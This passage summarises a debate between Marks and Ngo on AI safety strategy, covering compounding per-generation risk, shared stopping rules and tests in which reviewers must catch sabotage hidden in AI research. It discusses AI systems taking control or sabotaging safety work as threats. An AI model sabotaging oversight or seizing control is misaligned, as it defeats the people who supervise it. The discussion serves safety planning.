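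According to Marks, each generation of AI must not take control, must not sabotage the work of making the next generation safe, and must be good enough at that work to be useful. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of meeting these conditions, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only about 60 percent. At 99 percent per generation, it is about 90 percent.

Ngo mainly objects that nobody can reliably tell how close a system is to taking control, so a company could believe the plan was working until it failed. He would prefer to test whether the AI gains more power for itself than people gain by using it. That is a better test, but he admits that it is hard to say what counts as control.

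Marks compares himself to an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps the army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and added that if accurate weapons attract huge investment, and people who want to prevent war start to see working on them as the natural career, the effort to prevent the war is finished.

Marks checks whether his own alignment work mainly helps a single company by asking whether it would be good for every developer to have the results. Another check is to compare how much automation speeds up capabilities research and safety research. If an AI system becomes twice as fast at improving models but only 10 percent faster at finding their faults, automation has made the safety problem harder.

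*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* suggests a stopping rule that several companies could share. The companies would maintain a set of tests, and an independent body would run them. Once any model passed an agreed threshold, all the companies would stop training much stronger models until they had met safety conditions set in advance. No company could weaken the threshold without public notice and the others' agreement.

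For automated research, one of those conditions could be that human reviewers catch at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage that outside testers have hidden in the AI's work. The testers would have to invent new kinds of sabotage each time, because reviewers may learn to recognise the old ones. Even a perfect score would show only that the reviewers can catch the kinds the testers thought of.
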